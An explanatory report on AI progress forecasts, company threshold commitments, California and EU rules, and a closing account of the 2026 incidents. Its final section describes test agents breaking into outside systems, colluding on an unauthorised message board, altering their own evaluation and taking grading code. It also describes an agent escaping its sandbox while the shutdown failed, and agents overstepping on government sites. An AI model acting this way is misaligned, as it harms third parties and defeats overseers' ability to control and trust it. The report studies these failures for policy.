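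One difficulty is that loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 settles the answer to a hard mathematics problem, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The model goes from almost always wrong to always right, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005.

Progress on long tasks is also hard to foresee, because a steady improvement in each step can look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Someone who knew the number of steps and the success rate for each could predict the jump, but for most useful tasks nobody knows either.

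Trends on particular tests can also reverse. In one test, models judge whether a bet was wise given what the person knew at the time, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, until GPT-4 got almost every question right.

Pretraining is also only the first stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure this stage at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so it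 did not reflect most of the company's progress.

A scaling law also assumes that data quality and model design stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better design 3.7 times. The results may differ for the largest models, but gains of this size can easily make a forecast based only on scale wrong.

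### The acceleration of 2026

The graph that prompted Yudkowsky's remark appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should track loss because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. The graph covered 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

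A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop in loss was catching up, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little data.

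Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, which could hide the change.

METR had already spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

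Outsiders cannot properly check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2025 may instead have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only once, so it may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that the earlier speed-up coincided with reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

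METR partly allows for this, since it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI is the main cause. The cause matters for forecasting because the effect of a one-off improvement in training would fade, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could speed it up further.

### How forecasters changed their minds

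Many forecasters rely on another of METR's measures, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes a new estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years at the old rate, and to about 116 hours at the new one.

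Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only about 50% faster than usual. He then expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

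In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that AI was progressing more slowly than in its scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates and said they were somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

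Three months later they changed their forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their old scenario. In August, such a speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

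Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had been struck by AI's progress in subjects where computers can check the answers, and by what that progress implied for AI research.

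These revisions are less independent than they look, because METR's report was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Patel cites it too. If METR has mistaken a delayed benefit of reasoning models for the effect of AI-driven research, both forecasts lose some of their support.

Erdil still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the debate Patel hosted in November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. But they agreed that even 20% was high enough to need a serious plan, so governments can start preparing without first deciding who is right.

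### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of effect

Hinton's forecast about radiologists covered both what AI would be able to do and what hospitals would do as a result. In 2025 he said he had been thinking only of reading images and had spoken too broadly. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. AI may even increase the demand for radiologists. If it cut the time they need for each scan by 20%, but cheaper scans led doctors to order 30% more, radiologists would have 4% more work.

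Other gaps between ability and effect are harder to foresee. AI agents can write code quickly, but somebody usually has to review it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which programmers produced more code but did not finish more software, because reviewing took up the time that agents saved. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) discusses a similar complaint from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that models' weakness at learning on the job has limited their usefulness.

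Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI's effects. In the survey that was 7 points too optimistic about software faults in 2025, they underestimated leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Forecasts about jobs are especially hard to check. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. Head Topics reported that young people in Canada were also finding fewer openings in jobs with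 little exposure to AI, so a weak economy may explain part of the change.

These findings are compatible, since employers may be hiring fewer beginners while keeping existing staff, and the effect may differ between countries. But they do not settle whether Amodei was right, and his five-year prediction runs until 2030. Economists may need years to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects employers, whereas a mathematics test can be scored within hours.

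### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

Psychologists have tried to study some social effects before a technology arrives. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose doing this systematically by putting people into a simulation of a future technology, changing one feature at a time, and measuring both how people behave and what they think. They present this as a way out of Collingridge's dilemma, since it would provide evidence while the technology is still easy to change.

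Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own work on driverless cars, which began in 2016. They asked people what a car should do if it could not avoid hitting somebody. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that protected their passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million such decisions from around the world and found large differences between cultures. The researchers say studies like these have influenced policy recommendations and some laws.

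In other experiments, people played cooperation games with software agents years before such agents were common. They cooperated less with a helpful machine than with another person, partly because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine. This is a warning for companies that now use AI agents to negotiate with people.

People may not behave in a simulation as they would in real life. Rahwan and colleagues accept this limitation, and note that people are often bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations. Researchers also have to guess how companies will sell the technology. The early studies asked whether people would buy a driverless car that might sacrifice its passengers, but fully driverless cars have so far arrived mainly as taxis, whose passengers do not choose how the car is programmed.

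Such experiments work best for studying individuals' immediate reactions. Rahwan and colleagues imagine that a simulation of social media could have revealed in advance that people would compare themselves with others and feel worse. The simulation could hardly have shown what would happen to a teenager whose friends had all joined, or to newspapers that lost their advertisers, because those effects depended on millions of people and companies responding to one another over several years.

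## Making AI development wait for evidence of safety, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to stop.

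The letter cited past halts to human cloning and gain-of-function research as proof that societies can pause a dangerous technology. It called for the laboratories to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, with independent experts checking compliance.

No leading company stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, but that the company was not yet training GPT-5. The letter also gave no test for when training could safely resume. Musk announced his own AI company in July. Biologists had kept their pause in 1974 partly because most of them depended on a public funder that could withdraw its money. AI companies, by contrast, were competing for customers and investors, and any that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others.

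It did help make AI risk a political subject. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, where governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio.

### The evidence dilemma

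Governments that act on early evidence may choose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for proof, they may act only after the damage is done. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma. It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that rules can become entrenched as well as technologies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) therefore warns against premature policies as well as delay.

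Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Suppose a parliament takes 18 months to turn evidence into law. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about sixfold at the older rate that METR measured, and about 35-fold at METR's newer rate.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended using simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, without waiting for observed harm. It also favoured rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies disclose their safety practices and report accidents.

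Companies and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. Leading AI companies began to adopt such plans, called threshold commitments, in September 2023, six months after the letter.

### How a threshold commitment works

A company that makes a threshold commitment has to take five steps, shown here with the example of biological weapons:

1. **Name a dangerous ability.** The model could help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
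2. **Choose a test.** Volunteers plan how to obtain such a weapon, some with the model's help and others with only the internet, and experts mark the plans.
3. **Set a level.** The company decides how much the model must improve the plans before it counts as dangerous.
4. **Fix a safeguard.** The company promises to block such requests and protect the model from theft, or not to release it.
5. **Decide who checks.** Someone has to judge whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguard works.

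Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Plans by volunteers with only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by those who also had the model scored 63%. Writing a plan is much easier than making a weapon, so the result did not prove that the model had the dangerous ability. But Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it applied its stronger safeguards that May as a precaution. OpenAI took the same precaution with one of its agents in July.

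These decisions show the main advantage of a threshold. The companies could act before anybody misused a model, and without agreeing on how likely misuse was. But a safeguard helps only if somebody has thought to name the dangerous ability and the test detects it.

Companies' promises were quite strict at first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change them.

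### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and AI that automates research. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Its rule on research follows the five steps, although it leaves the second one open:

| Step | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
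| Ability | AI could replace large, first-rate research teams or greatly speed up their work; for now Anthropic assesses only AI research |
| Test | No fixed test |
| Level | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Safeguards | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats; checks on models' behaviour; ambitious security research |
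| Who checks | The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide; outside reviewers comment in some cases |

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and training methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double speed, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

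This threshold is meant to detect the start of what Good called an intelligence explosion. Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July the company decided that the threshold would not apply if AI were helping a great deal but overall progress stayed level or slowed.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At the normal pace in this example, the combined gain over six months would be threefold. At double speed it would be ninefold, and far more could change unexpectedly between reports. The policy partly allows for this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

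In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, most importantly changing what happens when those safeguards are not ready. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. One recommendation is to protect models so well that even teams backed by leading states would be unlikely to misuse or steal them.

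Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If several companies are close together and one lacks strong safeguards, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

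Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which a team that takes more precautions than its rivals becomes less likely to win. But the early threshold commitments were valuable because they were supposed to hold under competition, and a commitment that lapses when a rival is close and careless gives little protection in the most dangerous kind of race.

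### What happened when models approached the levels

In August 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's framework defines this level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

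Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI made a new monitoring system mandatory for training its most capable models. The system checks signals inside the model as it produces each token and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It increases the computing power needed for training by about 20%.

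In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so, and described how the company had delayed the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. People outside OpenAI were using Astra by the autumn. Because of the threshold, OpenAI had spent time and money on safety before it had proof of harm.

The framework failed with a different model, which broke into the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Thresholds cannot trigger a safeguard in time if a company underestimates its model.

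With Anthropic's research threshold, the difficulty was telling whether it had been crossed. In August the company judged that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

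The day before, the company had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. A finding about the company's future pace does not clearly trigger that requirement.

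METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which is exactly the policy's threshold, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the company is above or below it. Anthropic was therefore right to let expectations count, but that makes its early warning depend on a forecast, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new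 advanced models.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that description, Anthropic had no clear lead, so its promise to delay when it is ahead would not have required the delay. This shows that a company may still slow down voluntarily, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again.

### What California and the European Union require

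In September 2025, California turned some of these voluntary practices into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while others must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

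| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Usually more than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories must give one to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Before release | Publish a report on the model | Send the AI Office a report; usually bring in independent evaluators |
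| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A model with 1 trillion weights would pass California's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

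Companies do not need permission under SB 53 to train or release a model. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework or makes false statements about its risks. This gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own safeguards and the state checks what they say about them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

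The EU has more control over AI developers than California does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, fine its developer, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

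### Why testing just before release is too late

Early safety frameworks focused on public release. But companies use their best models internally first, often to write code and help train later models. These models may have access to sensitive systems, and companies may rely on them to help assess whether those later models are safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

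Internal models may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off protections in the tests during which their models broke into other companies' systems. Developers have a good reason to do this, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every request to hack. The published results of such tests may then describe a model with safeguards, while employees or other AI systems use one without them.

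Outside evaluators have had little time to test AI models. Some have had no access before release, some have had less than a week, and a few have had more than 20 working days. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously.

Models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Evaluators who see only its answers may have no way to discover this. They might learn more from the model's internal activity or its training history, but they would need the developer's permission to examine either.

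The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing a model at intervals throughout its life. Evaluators could test it when it surpasses the previous best model during training, and again when the developer gives it new tools after release. This resembles how airlines inspect aircraft, but it requires somebody outside the company to know when these changes happen.

Evaluators embedded in a company, with roughly the access of an employee, would help with this. They could watch training as it happens, read internal records, and see how staff use unreleased models. They could also check trade secrets that the company would never publish and report only their conclusions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Apollo Research makes a similar case for outside reviews of training runs. It argues that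 one group of specialists could build expertise by reviewing several companies, though this works only if such reviews become normal.

Embedded evaluators provide oversight but have no control unless a law or contract gives it to them. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s, and those inspectors work for a regulator that can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator who finds a danger at an AI company, by contrast, may only be able to tell the managers, who may already know. The company may also decide how much the public learns. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted them and whether the missing information mattered.

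Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. As a first step towards that limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of future models. Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

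If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about an eighth of that time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out for half to three-quarters. Older models could still help, so neither wait would stop AI from speeding up research. But evaluators would have a fixed period to find problems before a new model began helping to develop its successors.

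### Prohibition, thresholds or resilience

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement, along with more than 100,000 other people. It set conditions for going ahead instead of a number of months, which addressed one weakness of the 2023 letter. Companies could still develop less powerful AI under the ban.

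Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, gives a fuller argument in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* He argues that developers' understanding has not kept up with the power of their systems, which was Wiener's worry too. Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system reliably care about people, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Even if such a system stayed obedient, competition would push business leaders and military commanders to accept its advice until they were only clicking "yes".

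Aguirre also thinks a race between states to build such systems would be extremely dangerous, because a country close to winning would threaten all the others and give them a strong reason to sabotage or attack it first. He concludes that the race can end only in catastrophic conflict or in victory for AI. This conclusion omits the first possibility he lists, that the countries agree to stop.

Some of his other evidence is weak. He counts a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make poison as an early loss of control, because the chatbot disobeys a direct request. But the developer trained it to refuse and can change that training, so the developer still controls it, even though the user does not.

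His argument depends on predicting the kind of danger, but not its details or date. He accepts that prediction is very difficult, and relies on general facts about competition and power. A ban would require more precise predictions, because developers would have to recognise superintelligence before they had built it. Developers have been poor at predicting what larger models will be able to do, which suggests that they should stop well short of superintelligence. That would mean giving up some useful systems.

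The ban might also be permanent, like the pause on mirror life, if researchers could show that superintelligence was safe only by building it. Waiting has some value because they can learn something from weaker systems, but a method that controls a weaker system may not control a stronger one.

The events of 2026 make Aguirre's worries about hurried developers more credible. They also show how hard it would be to agree on a ban, since even companies that wanted to slow down kept racing. Nobody has built superintelligence, so we cannot learn from these events whether people could control it.

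Amodei rejects a ban on AI development and prefers thresholds. He calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose enormous benefits, including cures for disease. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) also argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the size of the risk depends largely on how carefully developers work.

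This position assumes that people can name the most dangerous abilities in advance, detect them in time and build good enough safeguards before a rival overtakes them. The first assumption held fairly well in 2026, as frameworks from 2023 and 2024 had named cyberattacks and automated AI research, and both became pressing. The assumption about timely detection held for Astra but failed for the model that broke into Hugging Face. The assumption about safeguards is the least certain, because companies have repeatedly changed the safeguards they promised.

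Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" in which other companies copy its safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful work will be enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by staying near the front of AI development, Anthropic also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. Mowshowitz agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that federal law should leave states free to set stricter safety rules, and that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

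In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI is exceptional and compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to change their layout and how people worked.

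"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it relied on was a prescription for antibiotics, which meant a doctor already suspected an infection. Hospitals that discover such failures become more cautious, and regulators add rules.

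Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence to reduce uncertainty, and to make society resilient to attacks and accidents from any source. An email filter, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether or not an AI system wrote them. They accept rules for particular uses, such as the limits on automatic trading that followed the Flash Crash. But they oppose drastic limits on AI development because they think such limits would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

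This approach seems to need the least foresight, since a stronger hospital or power grid is useful in almost any future. But it depends on a prediction that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for people to adapt. The mixed evidence on jobs in 2026 fits that prediction reasonably well. The acceleration of AI research fits it less well, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster progress in AI methods would not by itself speed up the effects, because adoption would still be slow.

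The break-ins of 2026 count more directly against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. The models attacked outside companies while their developers were still testing them, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting a new product or reorganising a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a model with access to other people's computers is already deployed, whatever its developer calls it, and that ordinary security would have prevented much of the harm. If so, societies need to start building resilience inside the AI companies, well before a product reaches the public.

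## The incidents of 2026 and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. None of the companies had meant this to happen.

The largest case began at OpenAI in July, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They mainly seemed to want to learn how the scoring worked. Knowing that would help an agent get a good score, so this goal looks more like one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" than a rebellion.

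OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved, and so had given up its best chance of noticing the problem early. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the settings of the evaluation that OpenAI was using to judge them and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI could have shut down the test at any time, but only if someone had known there was a reason to. The company later called the break-in a "warning shot".

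Anthropic found the three incidents it disclosed by reviewing records of more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. An outside partner ran the tests, and a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet. Two of the companies whose systems the models entered did not notice until Anthropic told them.

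Spot checks would almost certainly have missed these incidents. If each one involved a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three.

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one that British government testers reported. People had made the original mistake, as Samuel would have pointed out, but a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence changed.

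CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. With four companies involved, it is hard to blame one company's training methods or one careless team.

### An alarm that worked and a switch that failed

OpenAI noticed its next incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for systems that developers do not yet trust, and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model kept running for two and a half hours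 after the monitor flagged it.

In this incident, people had the warning after 18 minutes, but the model ran for nearly two and a half hours more, over three times as long as the fault that almost bankrupted Knight Capital. For most of that time OpenAI had oversight without effective control, although discussions of human oversight usually assume that noticing a problem is the hard part. OpenAI said this incident was less serious than earlier ones, so the delay seems to have done little harm.

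The agent escaped even though its training had already penalised such escapes. OpenAI blocked the route at two layers, abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task.

Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found keys for access to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

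People could still stop and correct all these systems, so none of the incidents was a loss of control in the sense that matters most to a society. Particular parts of the control loop failed, and those parts can be repaired. The repairs may get harder, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that AI systems are becoming more difficult to monitor.

### Which responses are binding

OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with software tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

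OpenAI showed real restraint by stopping its main project in the middle of a race, but it chose when to stop and how confident it had to be before starting again, so nobody outside could hold it to either decision. It had also paused in July. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, so the company had been confident too early the first time.

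President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against.

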